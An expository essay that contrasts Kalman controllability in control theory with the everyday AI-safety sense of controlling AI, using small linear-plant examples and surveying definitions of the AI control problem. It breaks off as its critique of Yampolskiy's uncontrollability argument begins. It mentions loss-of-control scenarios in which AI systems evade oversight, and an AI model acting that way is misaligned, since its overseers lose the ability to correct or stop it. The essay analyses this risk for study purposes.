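# Kalman controllability and the everyday sense of controlling AI: do uncontrollability arguments confuse them?

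## What does "controllable" mean in control theory, and what does it mean to control an AI?

Control theory is the branch of engineering and mathematics that studies how to make a system, such as an aircraft or a chemical reactor, behave as intended by adjusting the few quantities its operators can change. Controllability, one of its basic concepts, goes back to Rudolf Kalman's 1960 paper *On the General Theory of Control Systems*. AI safety, the field that works on keeping AI systems from doing harm, came to use the word "control" separately. Its writers describe the AI control problem as how to keep advanced AI from acting against what people want while still benefiting from it. Some of them call advanced AI uncontrollable, meaning that this problem has no solution.

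"Controllable" therefore has two meanings. In control theory, a system is controllable if, for any two states, some input can drive it from the first to the second. In AI safety, controlling a system mostly means preventing it from doing what people do not want. A lift that travels to whichever floor its passengers choose is controllable in the engineer's sense, even if its doors sometimes open onto an empty shaft. A lift bolted to the ground floor is not controllable in that sense, but it cannot drop anyone.

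Exact theorems can establish whether a system is controllable in Kalman's sense, but that alone does not prove whether it is safe or will do harm. An argument that moves from Kalman's sense to the everyday one only because the two share a word commits the fallacy of equivocation, which means using a word in two senses when the reasoning is valid only if the word keeps the same meaning throughout.

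The wording now has practical consequences. California's Senate Bill 53 and the EU AI Act's code of practice for general-purpose AI both require developers to assess and mitigate the risk of "loss of control", although definitions of the phrase still vary widely.

### Kalman's definition

Kalman started from what engineers call the plant, meaning whatever they are trying to control. Its state is the smallest set of numbers that someone must know now in order to predict, given the future inputs, how the plant will behave from then on. For a cart on a straight track these are its position and its velocity. The inputs are the quantities that a controller may choose at each moment, like the pressure on an accelerator. If time runs in steps and the plant is linear, so that effects add up and scale in proportion to their causes, a single equation describes it:

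x(k+1) = Ax(k) + Bu(k)

Here x(k) is the state at step k, a list of n numbers, and u(k) is the input. The matrix A determines how the state would change without any input, and B determines which parts of the state the input directly affects, and how strongly.

Kalman wanted to do for control what Claude Shannon had done for communication. He asked, among other things, which intrinsic properties characterize a given, unalterable plant "as far as control is concerned". Controllability was part of his answer. It depends only on the matrices A and B, not on the design of any controller.

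Kalman's original definition is narrower than what is now called Kalman controllability. He called a state controllable if some control signal can bring the plant from that state to zero in finite time. If this holds for every state, the plant is "completely controllable". Zero is the rest state, where the plant remains as long as nobody acts on it. The idea came from dead-beat control, a practical method for reducing an error to exactly zero in finitely many steps. Engineers in the 1950s had noticed that they could usually build such a controller, but they had no rigorous proof. Kalman remarked that "a good theorem eventually becomes a definition", and he defined controllability as the condition under which dead-beat control works.

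Later writers replaced zero with any target state. IEEE's *Controllability*, a reference page from the electrical engineers' professional body, credits Kalman with formalising the property that an input can drive the state from any initial condition to any desired final one. The textbook chapter *Introduction and definition of controllability* gives essentially the same definition. The change came early, since the control theorist Elmer Gilbert (1963) quoted a definition of Kalman's that already included "any desired state".

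For the plants that Kalman studied, the two versions are equivalent. Suppose A has an inverse and each state has an input that brings it to zero within n steps. To get from a start s to a target t, an operator can take the state z = s − A^(−n)t and find the input that brings z to zero in n steps. If she applies that input from s instead, the plant ends at A^n(s − z), which equals t.

The equivalence breaks down when A has no inverse. Take a two-number state, let A have the rows (0, 1) and (0, 0), and let B be zero, so that the input does nothing. The state (3, 7) becomes (7, 0) and then (0, 0), and every other state also comes to rest within two steps. The plant is therefore controllable under a literal reading of the 1960 definition, even though no operator can steer it anywhere else. Kalman excluded such plants by assuming that A is invertible. This rules out little in engineering, because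 every discrete plant that comes from sampling a continuous linear one has an invertible A.

*Kalman controllability* means that, for any starting state and any target state, some input drives the system from one to the other in finite time. *Controllability to the origin* means that, from any starting state, some input brings the system to one fixed rest state. This second property is relevant to shutting down a machine, where the rest state is being switched off.

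### The rank test on a small example

To find out whether a linear plant has the property, nobody needs to try out inputs. Applying the equation n times gives

x(n) = A^n x(0) + A^(n−1)B u(0) + … + AB u(n−2) + B u(n−1).

The first term on the right is where the plant would have drifted by itself. The operator's contribution is a combination of the columns B, AB, …, A^(n−1)B, weighted by the inputs. If n of these columns are linearly independent, meaning that none is a combination of the others, their combinations fill the whole n-dimensional space and the operator can make up any difference between the drift and the target. If fewer are independent, she cannot move the plant's state in some directions. The plant is therefore controllable exactly when the matrix [B, AB, …, A^(n−1)B] has rank n.

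Waiting longer than n steps does not help, because once a new column depends on the earlier ones, so do all the columns after it. Kalman showed this for the single-input plant. (He wrote the test with inverse powers of A because he was asking which starting states an input can bring to zero, and solving for the starting state means inverting A. Multiplying through by a power of A gives the modern version.) *Mathematical Description of Linear Dynamical Systems* (Kalman, 1963) also shows that when the rank is less than n, it equals the number of state variables that the input does control.

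Take the cart. Its state is the pair (position, velocity). At each step the position grows by the velocity, and the operator's push adds to the velocity:

position(k+1) = position(k) + velocity(k)
velocity(k+1) = velocity(k) + u(k)

A has the rows (1, 1) and (0, 1), and B is the column (0, 1), so AB = (1, 1). The matrix with columns B and AB has determinant −1, which is not zero, so its rank is 2 and the cart is Kalman controllable.

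The same columns give the input. From rest at position 0, the state after two steps is (u(0), u(0) + u(1)). To bring the cart to rest at position 5, an operator solves u(0) = 5 and u(0) + u(1) = 0. She pushes with 5 and then with −5, and the cart goes from (0, 0) to (0, 5) to (5, 0). In general she needs both steps. This constraint on the final time, emphasized in a short proof by the French aerospace school ISAE-SUPAERO, applies to discrete systems but not to continuous ones.

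If the actuator instead shifts the position directly and leaves the velocity unchanged, B becomes (1, 0), AB is also (1, 0), and the rank drops to 1. The operator can still choose the cart's position at any given step, but a cart that starts with velocity 3 keeps that velocity forever.

### What the definition takes for granted

The cart example also shows how much the definition leaves out. The operator computed her pushes from A and B, so she had to know both exactly. That is often a reasonable assumption for engineered plants. Kalman called linearity a "very restrictive but standard" assumption and wrote that only fragmentary results were available for nonlinear plants and plants with randomness.

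She could also push as hard as she liked, and a target at position 5 million would have taken a push of 5 million. Kalman concluded that if a continuous plant is completely controllable, an operator can return any state to zero in an arbitrarily short time, which no real motor could do. He also found that when the input is limited, the operator can still bring every state to zero in directions where the plant does not grow by itself, but only states in a bounded region around zero in directions where it does. The plant x(k+1) = 2x(k) + u(k) is controllable by the rank test, and with unlimited input it can reach zero from anywhere in one step. If the input has to stay between −1 and 1, a start at 0.5 still reaches zero in one step, a start at 1 can at best stay at 1, and a start at 1.5 moves to 2, then 3, then 5, even if the operator pulls back as hard as she can.

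The cart example also had no disturbances, which are influences on the system that the controller does not choose, such as a gust of wind. The definition has no term for them, and Gilbert states that he leaves disturbance inputs out of his study. If a gust adds 1 to the velocity during the second step, the cart ends at (5, 1), and the two planned pushes do not correct the error.

The definition also places no restrictions on the states the system passes through. Suppose the cart starts at position 0 with velocity 3 and the operator has to bring it back to rest at 0. The pushes −6 and 3 do this in two steps, passing through the state (3, −3). This counts as a success even if there is a wall at position 2, which the cart would hit. No other input would avoid the wall, because the cart's position after one step is 3 whatever the operator does.

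Controllability requires only that a system can reach the target state, not that it can stay there. An operator can bring the cart to (5, 2), position 5 with velocity 2, by pushing with 5 and then −3. She cannot keep it there, because at the next step it will be at position 7. Kalman's own target was zero, where a system does stay once it arrives, but this is not true of every target the generalised definition allows.

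Kalman wanted to describe a property of the plant alone, so none of this is a defect. His paper goes on to discuss feedback, which means choosing each input from what the controller has just observed. He proved that to bring every state of a controllable plant to zero in the fewest possible steps, the input has to come from one particular feedback rule. But the definition of controllability requires only that a suitable input exists for each pair of start and target, assuming nothing goes wrong on the way.

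### Output controllability and stabilisability

Control theorists also define weaker properties with similar names. Output controllability is Kalman controllability applied only to the system's output, not its internal state. A system is stabilisable if feedback can make all of its growing components decay, even if it cannot affect some of the others.

In one of Kalman's examples, two identical components run side by side, each decaying towards zero by itself, and one input feeds both. Suppose it feeds them equally. The operator can then set their sum to any value, but no input affects their difference, which decays at its own rate. The system therefore fails the rank test for controllability. It is still output controllable if the sum is the only output, and it is stabilisable because the part that the input cannot affect decays to zero. Kalman's 1963 paper gives a physical case, an electrical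 network whose inductor and capacitor are matched so that one combination of flux and charge responds to the voltage source and another never does.

One common description of controllability is therefore too strong. The IEEE page calls it a necessary precondition for designing feedback controllers that "regulate or stabilize" a system. But the weaker property is enough for stabilising a system, and Kalman's pair of decaying components is stable without any control input.

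A plant that is not completely controllable can still be regulated in the ordinary sense if the part that no input reaches decays on its own, though one of Kalman's theorems seems to support the stronger claim that regulation requires controllability. Kalman measured the quality of regulation by adding up the squared errors over all future steps, with the error at step k multiplied by a weight μ^k. He proved that this problem has a solution for every positive μ, however large, if and only if the plant is completely controllable. But ordinary regulation doesn't require a solution for every μ. If a component that no input reaches halves at each step, its squared error falls by a factor of four, so the sum is finite for any μ below 4, including the natural choice μ = 1. The sum diverges only when the weights grow at least as fast as the squared errors shrink.

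### What people mean by controlling an AI

The philosopher Nick Bostrom did much to popularize the phrase "control problem". In *Superintelligence* (2014), he considers how to control what a machine far more intelligent than humans would do. His remedies fall into two groups. Capability control limits the harm the machine can do, for instance by confining it or fitting a shut-off mechanism. Motivation selection tries to give it aims that would not lead it to do harm. Stuart Russell's *Human Compatible* (2019) emphasizes the machine's aims. *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, by Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026), summarizes Russell's problem of control as the difficulty of ensuring that highly capable systems reliably act in accordance with human intentions and interests.

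The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy (2020), in *On Controllability of AI*, collected more than thirty definitions of the control problem and related problems before arguing that the control problem has no solution. Many of the definitions are about avoiding harm, such as building AIs that "will not do nasty things" or that do not harm humans. Others are about service, such as making a powerful AI do what people want or behave broadly as its operators intend. Others are about who holds power, such as keeping arbitrarily intelligent systems "strictly under human control", or ensuring that people can keep or regain control of a situation when the normal means of instructing the system have failed. Some economists' definitions treat the machine as an agent whose interests differ from those of the person who switches it on.

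Almost none of these definitions require that people be able to bring the AI into every state it could be in. A person who wants an AI never to do nasty things doesn't need an input that would make it do them. The clearest exception is a definition on which a solution to alignment should let people later "load" whatever system of principles or values they like. Like Kalman's definition, it requires that people be able to reach every target in a range, but the targets are value systems instead of states.

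Yampolskiy condenses the list into the question of how humanity can remain safely in control while benefiting from a superior form of intelligence. Just before this, he quotes a message to control engineers from Chong, a fellow control engineer, who wrote that in control terms the problem "arises from the risk posed by the lack of controllability of machines". This brings the engineering term into the discussion of AI, but Chong's next sentence explains the risk as an instability, "of sorts", of controllers. Stability and controllability are different properties. The plant x(k+1) = 2x(k) + u(k) is controllable but unstable, while the pair of decaying components is stable but not controllable. Chong was writing informally to interest colleagues in the problem, so it would be unfair to press his wording, but his remark shows how easily the technical and everyday vocabularies merge.

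Official language relies on the term "loss of control". The International AI Safety Report 2026, an expert assessment of general-purpose AI, treats it as a hypothesised risk in which, as ASIS International paraphrases it, at least one AI system operates beyond anyone's control and regaining control is expensive or even impossible. According to Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*, the report connects such scenarios with systems that develop the ability to evade oversight and execute long-term plans. The definition is circular, because it uses the word "control" to explain loss of control. Unlike the harm-avoiding definitions, however, it includes how hard it is to regain control, so a system that escapes control but that its operators can easily recover does not meet it.

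Another usage separates control from good behaviour. The forum post *Separating the "control problem" from the "alignment problem"* reserves "control" for measures that let people contain an AI and recover from damage without directly shaping its policy, such as monitoring, limits on its capabilities and a kill switch. In this sense, whether an AI is under control depends on whether such measures are in place, regardless of whether it is well-meaning or malevolent. The post is one writer's attempt to clear up a personal confusion and carries no authority, but the confusion is common. People who talk about controlling an AI may mean that it does nothing bad, or that they could stop it if it did.

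Chin and colleagues begin by complaining that the literature discusses the loss of control at length without first establishing what control is. They define control as "the ability to set plausibly attainable goals" that are not a foregone conclusion, and to achieve them reliably. A goal is a desired state of the world or a set of such states. Under this definition, failing to travel faster than light is not a loss of control, because that goal is not attainable. People can win the lottery but not reliably, so they do not control whether they win. Humanity does not control the sunrise, because the sun will rise whatever anyone does.

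On this account, an individual or a group needs four things to be in control. It must be able to set and reset its goals. It needs a working loop of sensing, deciding and intervening. It needs enough capacity to deal with disturbances, which cyberneticists call requisite variety. And the parts of whatever system it uses must have compatible goals. The paper gives the example of a farmer who has influence over his fields and gets a great harvest, but still does not get what he wants, because he cannot cook and so stays hungry.

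This moves the question from whether people control the AI to whether people can still get what they care about. They may lose that ability to a system far short of superintelligence, without the system gaining control of anything. The shift is useful for policy but makes comparison with Kalman awkward, because the definition mixes the two senses. An entity that can set and achieve various goals has a range of reachable states, which is close to Kalman's idea, except that only plausible goals count, not every state. The reliability requirement brings in disturbances, which Kalman left out. A goal may also be a set of states, such as "no catastrophe", so the definition covers prevention too. A statement that humanity is losing control in this sense could therefore mean either that its options are narrowing or that its protections are failing.

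Chin and colleagues also record that other disciplines define control in widely different ways. In a military definition, control is the authority a commander exercises over part of the activities of subordinate organisations. In a management textbook, it is the process by which managers ensure that the people they supervise carry out intended strategies. Some social theorists deny that anyone controls social systems and hold that outsiders can only perturb them. Even the engineering textbooks they cite describe the aim of a control system as making some output behave in a desired way by manipulating an input. That aim is much looser than controllability, and engineers control things every day without being able to put them in every state.

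### Standards, philosophy and ordinary speech

Standards bodies have their own official definitions of controllability. In ISO/IEC 22989, the international vocabulary standard for AI, and ISO/IEC TS 8200, a technical specification on the controllability of automated AI systems, it mainly means that a person or another outside agent can intervene in how the system functions. A stop button would provide much of this. ISO 26262, the functional safety standard for road vehicles, uses the word for the ability of the driver, or others involved, to avert harm by reacting in time when something has gone wrong. This is a simple case of control as prevention, in which the fault is the disturbance and a crash is the unwanted state. A car could be controllable under any of the three standards and still fail Kalman's test because of some variable that nobody needs to influence.

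Non-engineers also use the Kalman sense of control, not only the preventive one. In *Elbow Room* (1984), a book about free will, the philosopher Daniel Dennett proposed that A controls B when A can drive B into whichever state A wants within B's normal range. Apart from the restriction to normal states, this is Kalman's idea expressed in terms of agents and what they want. In a later lecture, Dennett (2019) stressed that all of a drone pilot's work depends on feedback loops that carry current information about the effects of each push on the joystick. His 1984 definition does not mention feedback. An input that would put the drone where the pilot wants it exists whether or not she can see the drone, but without feedback she is unlikely to find that input.

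Physics has a definition of the same form. *Physical limits of inference* (2007) is a mathematical study of devices that observe, predict or control the world around them. It says that a device controls a quantity if, for every yes-or-no question about the quantity's value and for each of the two answers, some setting of the device forces that answer and makes the device's own conclusion agree with it. The paper proves that no device can control itself, and that no two distinguishable devices can control each other. This theorem rules out the power to force every answer. A device without that power may still be able to force the one answer that matters to its owner, so the theorem by itself does not show that anything dangerous must happen.

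Philosophers of action use a less demanding notion of control. In *Can AI systems have free will?* (2026), an intention controls the raising of an arm if the arm would not have gone up without the intention and would have gone up with it in other, similar circumstances. The intention is then a "control variable" for the outcome. Here the AI is the possible controller, and the test is whether its actions vary systematically with its goals. Passing this test does not show how many outcomes the AI could bring about.

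In everyday speech, "control" can mean directing something or keeping it within limits. In a blog post that deliberately uses "control" in place of "values", tsvibt (2022) lists dozens of related words, including "steer", "drive" and "pilot" for the first sense and "constrain", "regulate" and "rein" for the second. A driver who has control of a car can take it down whichever road she chooses. When firefighters say a blaze is under control, they mean that it will not spread, not that they can send it wherever they please. Native speakers switch between these senses without effort, which is why an author can slip from one to the other in an argument without noticing.

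### The two terms

From here on, *Kalman controllability* means, as before, that for every starting state and every target state, some input takes the system from the first to the second in finite time.

*Prevention* is the everyday sense of control, defined precisely enough to compare with Kalman controllability. Suppose the system follows x(k+1) = Ax(k) + Bu(k) + w(k), where w(k) is the disturbance from the outside world at step k, and some set of states is unwanted. A feedback policy is a rule that picks each input based on what the controller has observed so far. Prevention is possible from a given starting state if some feedback policy keeps the state out of the unwanted set at every step, for all disturbances within an agreed range. The same definition applies to nonlinear systems, with a different equation for the dynamics.

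A system is controllable in Kalman's sense if, for each target state, some input brings the system there, even if it doesn't stay. Preventing unwanted states requires a single policy that works against every disturbance and keeps working. Prevention also depends on which states people have marked as unwanted, which the rank test doesn't consider.

Prevention is deliberately narrower than the AI control problem, which also requires that people benefit from the machine. For example, never turning a computer on achieves prevention but doesn't solve the control problem, because nobody benefits from it.

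## Can a system have one property without the other?

A system can be controllable in Kalman's sense even if nobody can keep it safe, and it can fail Kalman's test even if it is easy to keep safe. Examples with one or two state variables show both cases. The two properties can occur separately because their definitions combine the quantifiers "for every" and "there is" differently.

### The two definitions side by side

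A system is *Kalman controllable* if, for every start s and every target t, some finite sequence of inputs u(0), …, u(N−1) takes it from x(0) = s to x(N) = t.

*Prevention* from a start s means that some feedback policy keeps x(k) outside the unwanted set at every step k, for every sequence of disturbances within the agreed range.

The order of "for every" and "there is" matters. Every lock in a building can have a key that opens it without there being one key that opens them all. Controllability is like having a key for each lock, since the operator may use a different input for each pair of start and target, whereas prevention needs something closer to a master key.

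Control theorists have studied prevention separately for more than fifty years. Bertsekas (1972), in *Infinite-Time Reachability of State-Space Regions by Using Feedback Control*, asked when feedback can force the state of an uncertain system to stay in a chosen region for all time. Such a region is now usually called an invariant set. *Characterization, Verification and Computation of Robust Controlled Invariants for Monotone Dynamical Systems* (2023) describes this as a set for which some controller keeps the state inside for all time once it starts there. Prevention is possible from a given starting state exactly when that state belongs to an invariant set containing no unwanted state.

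Whether unwanted states can be prevented depends on which states people call unwanted, but the result of the rank test does not. If people call no state unwanted, prevention is trivially possible in any plant, and if they call every state unwanted, it is impossible in any plant.

The definitions also differ in how they treat time. Controllability requires the system to reach the target state at one moment, but doesn't restrict its state before or after. Paden, Yong and Frazzoli (2015), in *Asymptotically reachable states and related symmetry in systems theory*, consider a cart in continuous time that moves forward at speed 1 and has just passed the target position by a tiny distance. The target state is that position at that same speed. To reach it, the cart has to reverse, and its negative velocity puts it more than 1 away from the target state, however small the original miss was. Once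 the cart arrives, it leaves immediately because it is moving at speed 1.

Landing a helicopter on a slope poses the same problem. A helicopter that tilts to match the ground accelerates sideways, so it can reach the landing state but cannot hover there. In a simulation of a Sikorsky UH-60, the errors of a simplified model left the aircraft about two metres from the target at the planned moment of touchdown. Correcting such a miss took large manoeuvres to try the landing again.

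Keeping the state in a region forever is also a stronger requirement than keeping it there for any chosen number of steps. An operator who must light a fuse but may choose its length can delay the explosion past any date but cannot prevent it. Bertsekas constructed a numerical example in which, for any given number of steps, some policy holds the state in the region that long, but no policy holds it there forever. He also showed that this cannot happen in a linear plant if the region is bounded and both the region and the set of allowed inputs include their boundaries.

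Kalman's definition does not include disturbances. In prevention, they can take any value in the agreed range, and much depends on what the operator knows when she acts. *On the Limits of Robust Control Under Adversarial Disturbances* (Trodden, Maestre and Ishii, 2025) uses the standard setting, in which she knows the current state but not the current disturbance. *A Forward Reachability Perspective on Control Barrier Functions and Discount Factors* (2023) assumes an even less favourable setting for continuous time, in which the disturbance may depend on the input she is applying at that moment. The problem is easier if she can measure the disturbance before she acts, so *Automaton-based Implicit Controlled Invariant Set Computation for Discrete-Time Linear Systems* (2021) gives separate definitions for disturbances that she can and cannot measure.

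An input that would work can also exist without anyone being able to work out a rule for choosing it. For a controllable linear plant, finding the inputs is fairly easy, because the columns used in the rank test also give the inputs. A safe policy is usually harder to find. Rungger and Tabuada (2016), in *Computing Robust Controlled Invariant Sets of Linear Systems*, wrote that computing the largest region an operator can hold was still an open problem for most types of limits on states and inputs. They offered approximations, but the computation these require can grow exponentially with the number of steps. The definition of prevention requires only that a policy exists. To use one, people must also be able to find it and run it on their sensor data. The examples below avoid this difficulty because the policies are short formulas and the operator sees the whole state.

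Finally, limiting the input does not change A or B, so the rank test gives the same result for a strong motor and a weak one. But the motor's strength can determine whether prevention is possible.

### Five plants

In the five plants below, "unwanted" means more than 1 away from zero. This applies to both components of the first plant, the cart's position, and the single state variable of each of the others.

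| Plant | Conditions | Passes the rank test | Prevention possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| x1(k+1) = 0.5·x1(k), x2(k+1) = 1.2·x2(k) + u(k) | disturbances up to 0.4 on each component | no | yes |
| Cart: p(k+1) = p(k) + v(k), v(k+1) = v(k) + u(k) | start at p = 0.9, v = 0.5; unlimited input | yes | no |
| x(k+1) = 2x(k) + u(k) + w(k) | disturbance w up to 1.2 either way; unlimited input | yes | no |
| x(k+1) = 2x(k) + u(k) | input at most 0.5 either way; start beyond 0.5 | yes | no |
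| x(k+1) = 2x(k) | no input; any start except zero | no | no |

The plant in the third row would have both properties if its disturbance never exceeded 0.8. The operator could then choose u = −2x at every step, which would make the next state equal to the disturbance and keep it within the limit. All four combinations are therefore possible, so neither property implies the other.

### An uncontrollable plant that is easy to keep safe

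In the first plant, A has the rows (0.5, 0) and (0, 1.2), and B is the column (0, 1). AB is (0, 1.2), a multiple of B, so the matrix [B AB] has rank 1, and controllability requires rank 2. The input never affects the first component, x1, which halves at each step when there are no disturbances. The operator therefore cannot bring the plant from (0, 0) to (1, 0). Nor can she bring it from (1, 0) to exactly (0, 0), because repeated halving never reaches zero, so the plant lacks controllability to the origin as well.

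The second component grows by a fifth at each step if nobody intervenes. The operator uses the policy u = −0.7·x2, which turns 1.2·x2 into 0.5·x2, so both components now halve at each step, before disturbances are added. If the state is in the square where neither component exceeds 1 in size, and disturbances of up to 0.4 act on each, then after one step each component is at most 0.5 + 0.4 = 0.9 in size. The state is still in the square, and the same calculation applies to every later step. If the state starts at the corner (1, 1) and the disturbances always push outwards by 0.4, both components go to 0.9, then 0.85, then 0.825, and approach 0.8.

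The policy keeps the system safe only against disturbances of up to 0.5. A steady disturbance of 0.6 on the first component moves that component from 0 to 0.6, then 0.9, then 1.05, and the operator cannot prevent it.

Engineers rely on plants like this one. Lecture notes in MIT OpenCourseWare's *Feedback Control Systems* (2010) describe systems with dynamics that an engineer may be unaware of and cannot influence but knows to be stable, and treat this as enough to work with. This condition is called stabilisability. Bertsekas proved that if a linear plant with bounded disturbances is stabilisable and the operator's input range is large enough, feedback can hold the state within some region. Whether such a region fits inside the limits that people care about depends on the size of the disturbances, as the example with 0.6 shows.

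The result of the rank test can also change when nothing of practical importance does. Hogg (2025), in *Advanced Control Systems*, describes an uncontrollable electrical network much like Kalman's. A slight drift in the resistances, for example from temperature, makes the network controllable, but driving it to states it could not reach before takes a very large input. Paden and colleagues describe a similar circuit, with two capacitors on one voltage source, that fails the test only if the two time constants match exactly.

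The same thing happens in the first plant if B changes from (0, 1) to (0.001, 1). The rank rises to 2, so the operator can now drive the plant from any state to any other. But to move it from (0, 0) to (1, 0) in two steps, she has to apply inputs of about −1,429 and then 1,714. After the first input, the second component is about −1,429, far outside the limit of 1 in size that each component must stay within. The old policy still works as well as before. It now adds at most 0.0007 to the first component, which after one step is at most 0.9007 in size. The plant has therefore become controllable without any change in the prospects for keeping it safe.

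### Controllable plants that nobody can keep safe

The cart from the previous section passes the rank test. Suppose it must stay within 1 of the origin and starts at position 0.9 with velocity 0.5. Its next position is 1.4 however hard the operator pushes, because a push affects the position one step late, as it did with the wall at position 2. If she pushes with −1.9 and then with 1.4, the cart goes from (0.9, 0.5) to (1.4, −1.4) to (0, 0). This meets Kalman's standard, even with a rest state as the target, but it fails the standard of prevention because the cart leaves the allowed range on the first step.

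The same cart can stay within the allowed range from other starting points. The policy u = −p − 2v, which produced those two pushes, brings the cart to rest at the origin in two steps, and the only position in between is p + v. So if neither p nor p + v exceeds 1 in size, the cart never leaves the allowed range, and if either does, no policy can keep it in range. For example, a cart at 0.9 with velocity 0.05 moves to 0.95 and then stops at 0. Whether prevention is possible therefore depends on where the cart starts, but controllability does not. Bertsekas accounts for this by distinguishing regions where an operator can keep the system inside from at least one starting point in the region from those where she can do so from every starting point.

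A controllable system can fail to stay within its allowed range even when its input acts without the cart's delay. In the plant x(k+1) = 2x(k) + u(k) + w(k), the input acts on the state directly, and without disturbances the operator can reach any target in one step. Suppose the state must stay between −1 and 1, and the disturbance w can take any value between −1.2 and 1.2. The operator can choose u to give 2x + u any value c, so the next state is c + w. If c is zero or positive, a disturbance of 1.2 puts the state at 1.2 or above, and if c is negative, a disturbance of −1.2 puts it below −1.2. Whatever she chooses, some disturbance takes the state out of the allowed range in one step. Her best choice is c = 0, which keeps the state between −1.2 and 1.2. Even an infinitely strong motor would not improve on this, because she has to choose u before she knows w. If she could measure w first,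 she would choose u = −2x − w and keep the state at exactly zero.

This example is a special case of a theorem by Trodden and colleagues. They assume a linear plant that passes the rank test and has limits on state and input, and ask how large the disturbances must be before no policy can hold the state in the allowed region. Under their single-step bound, a plant with one state variable has no such policy if the range of the disturbance is wider than the allowed region. Here the disturbance has a range of 1.2 and the allowed region has a width of 1. Rungger and Tabuada also assume controllability throughout, but because controllability does not guarantee prevention, their algorithm must still allow for an empty answer, which means that no feedback can enforce the limits.

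The operator in this example would fail even under a less strict safety standard. The current one counts a plant as unsafe if any possible sequence of disturbances would defeat the operator, which is too strict for some applications. A dam, for example, need not withstand every physically possible flood. But suppose nobody is working against the operator and w is random, with every value between −1.2 and 1.2 equally likely and each step independent of the others. Even if she aims perfectly, the state leaves the allowed range with probability one sixth at each step. The chance that it leaves at least once in ten steps is about 84 per cent, and over an unlimited time it is certain to leave.

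Suppose there is no disturbance, but the motor is weaker, so that u stays between −0.5 and 0.5 in x(k+1) = 2x(k) + u(k). The state then runs away from any start beyond ±0.5, just as it did beyond ±1 in the previous section, where the input limit was 1. If it starts above 0.5, its distance above 0.5 at least doubles at each step, even if the operator pulls back with full force. From a start at 0.501, full force keeps the state within its own limit for eight steps, but it reaches 1.012 on the ninth, and no allowed input could have prevented this.

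A plant with a motor this weak is not controllable in the full sense of the definition, because it lacks the inputs needed to reach distant targets. It still passes the rank test, and engineers routinely describe such a plant as controllable. So this case shows a limit of the test more than a separation between the two properties. The cart and the plant with disturbances do separate them, since both fail even with unlimited input.

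The weak motor does much worse when there are small disturbances. Suppose the operator wants to hold the state within some distance r of zero against disturbances of size up to d. A disturbance can move the next state by up to d in either direction from where she aims, so r must be at least d. She must also be able to recover from the edge of the region when the disturbance pushes outwards, which requires 2r − 0.5 + d to be at most r, so r must be at most 0.5 − d. Both conditions can hold only if d is at most 0.25. Above that, every policy fails, even if the allowed region is enlarged from 1 to 1,000. Trodden and colleagues prove more generally that, for a component that grows by itself, the critical disturbance is the operator's largest input divided by the growth factor, here 0.5 divided by 2. It does not depend on the size of the allowed region unless the region is very small. A larger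 region does help for a component that decays by itself.

They also consider the result from an attacker's side. An attacker who can inject false signals as strong as the operator's own could cancel whatever she does. In a plant whose state doubles at each step, he needs only a little more than half that strength to guarantee that the state eventually escapes, even if the operator has detected the attack.

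Actuator limits are a serious problem in practice. In *Respect the unstable*, Stein (2003) discusses the combined effects of instability, limited inputs and related constraints on the feedback control of inherently unstable systems, and notes that inadequate control in such cases has led to deaths. Glattfelder and Schaufelberger (2005) studied unstable plants whose actuators are limited in both position and speed. They found that the standard remedy for saturated actuators could not enlarge the very small region from which the controller can recover, and they proposed another design that makes better use of the actuator's range, although no design can exceed the actuator's physical limits.

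### The missing premise

The last plant, x(k+1) = 2x(k), has no input, so it fails the rank test with a rank of zero. If the state starts at 0.1, it goes to 0.2, 0.4, 0.8 and 1.6, and nobody can change that sequence.

The operator of the first plant has no more influence over x1 than anyone has over this doubling state. Unlike this plant, the first is safe, because x1 halves at every step instead of doubling. So the argument "part of this system is beyond anyone's influence, therefore nobody can prevent harm" is valid only with the further premise that this part will take the system into the unwanted set whatever the operator does with the rest.

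Whether the part beyond influence is unstable is easier to check than this premise, but it cannot replace the premise, because growth is not the same as harm. A car's odometer reading rises for as long as the car is in use, and the driver cannot lower it by steering or braking, but no reading is unwanted. Decay does not guarantee safety either. If x1 starts at 3 and halves at each step, its next value is 1.5, and if people want to avoid values between 1 and 2, no input can prevent this.

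The condition "whatever the operator does with the rest" also matters, because harm often requires two things to happen together. A town may have no influence over a river but control the floodgate above it, and it floods only if the water is high and the gate is open. Similarly, suppose x1 doubles at each step and no input affects it, the operator can steer x2 freely, and a state is unwanted only if both components exceed 1. If the operator keeps x2 at zero, the system never enters the unwanted set, however large x1 grows. The system is neither controllable nor stabilisable, but prevention is easy. The measures that Bostrom calls capability control are meant to work this way.

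If even one harmful component is beyond everyone's influence, the argument succeeds, even if the operator can steer a thousand others, and it relies very little on controllability theory. But the rank test cannot show that such a component exists. Arguing from uncontrollability to unavoidable harm also requires evidence about how the uncontrollable part will behave and whether anything else could prevent the harm.

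The opposite inference fails too. Proving that some input can bring a machine into any of its states would not show that anyone can keep it safe. The cart and the plant with disturbances are counterexamples.

### When people want states to be out of reach

For any state of a controllable system, including an unsafe one, some input can bring the system there. An operator with a good policy never chooses the inputs that lead to unsafe states, but a careless successor or someone who takes over the controls could.

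Suppose an attacker seizes the input of the first plant. He can set x2 to any value in one step, but he cannot affect x1, which stays below 0.9 after the first step as long as the disturbances stay within their agreed range. Nobody can misuse x1 because nobody, including the operator, can influence it. This protection may sometimes be a drawback for the operator, for instance if she needs x1 to be at 0.8 for some useful purpose.

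Preventing an outcome always means making some states unreachable for someone. Once the operator runs her policy, only the disturbance still influences the plant, and it can be treated as an opponent's input. The policy succeeds exactly when no permitted sequence of disturbances leads to an unwanted state. An opponent who could drive the plant from any state to any other could reach an unwanted one, so a system with at least one unwanted state is safe only if its disturbances cannot control it in Kalman's sense.

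Whether it is good or bad that a system can't reach every state therefore depends on which states it can't reach. If a machine can't reach the state in which it is switched off, its owners have a problem, but if the unreachable states are the unwanted ones, the safeguards are working. For example, a bank puts a time lock on its vault so that no combination will open it before morning, which gives the vault fewer reachable states at night than one without the lock.

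## Does Yampolskiy's argument slide between the two senses?

Yampolskiy's 2020 paper uses the engineers' term "controllability" in its title, cites control theory, and concludes that people cannot fully control advanced AI. It is therefore a good place to check whether anyone supplies the missing premise or instead relies on the two senses sharing a word. Yampolskiy's 2022 journal article, *On the Controllability of Artificial Intelligence*, repeats the argument in nearly the same words, and a chapter of his 2024 book, *AI: Unexplainable, Unpredictable, Uncontrollable*, follows the same outline.

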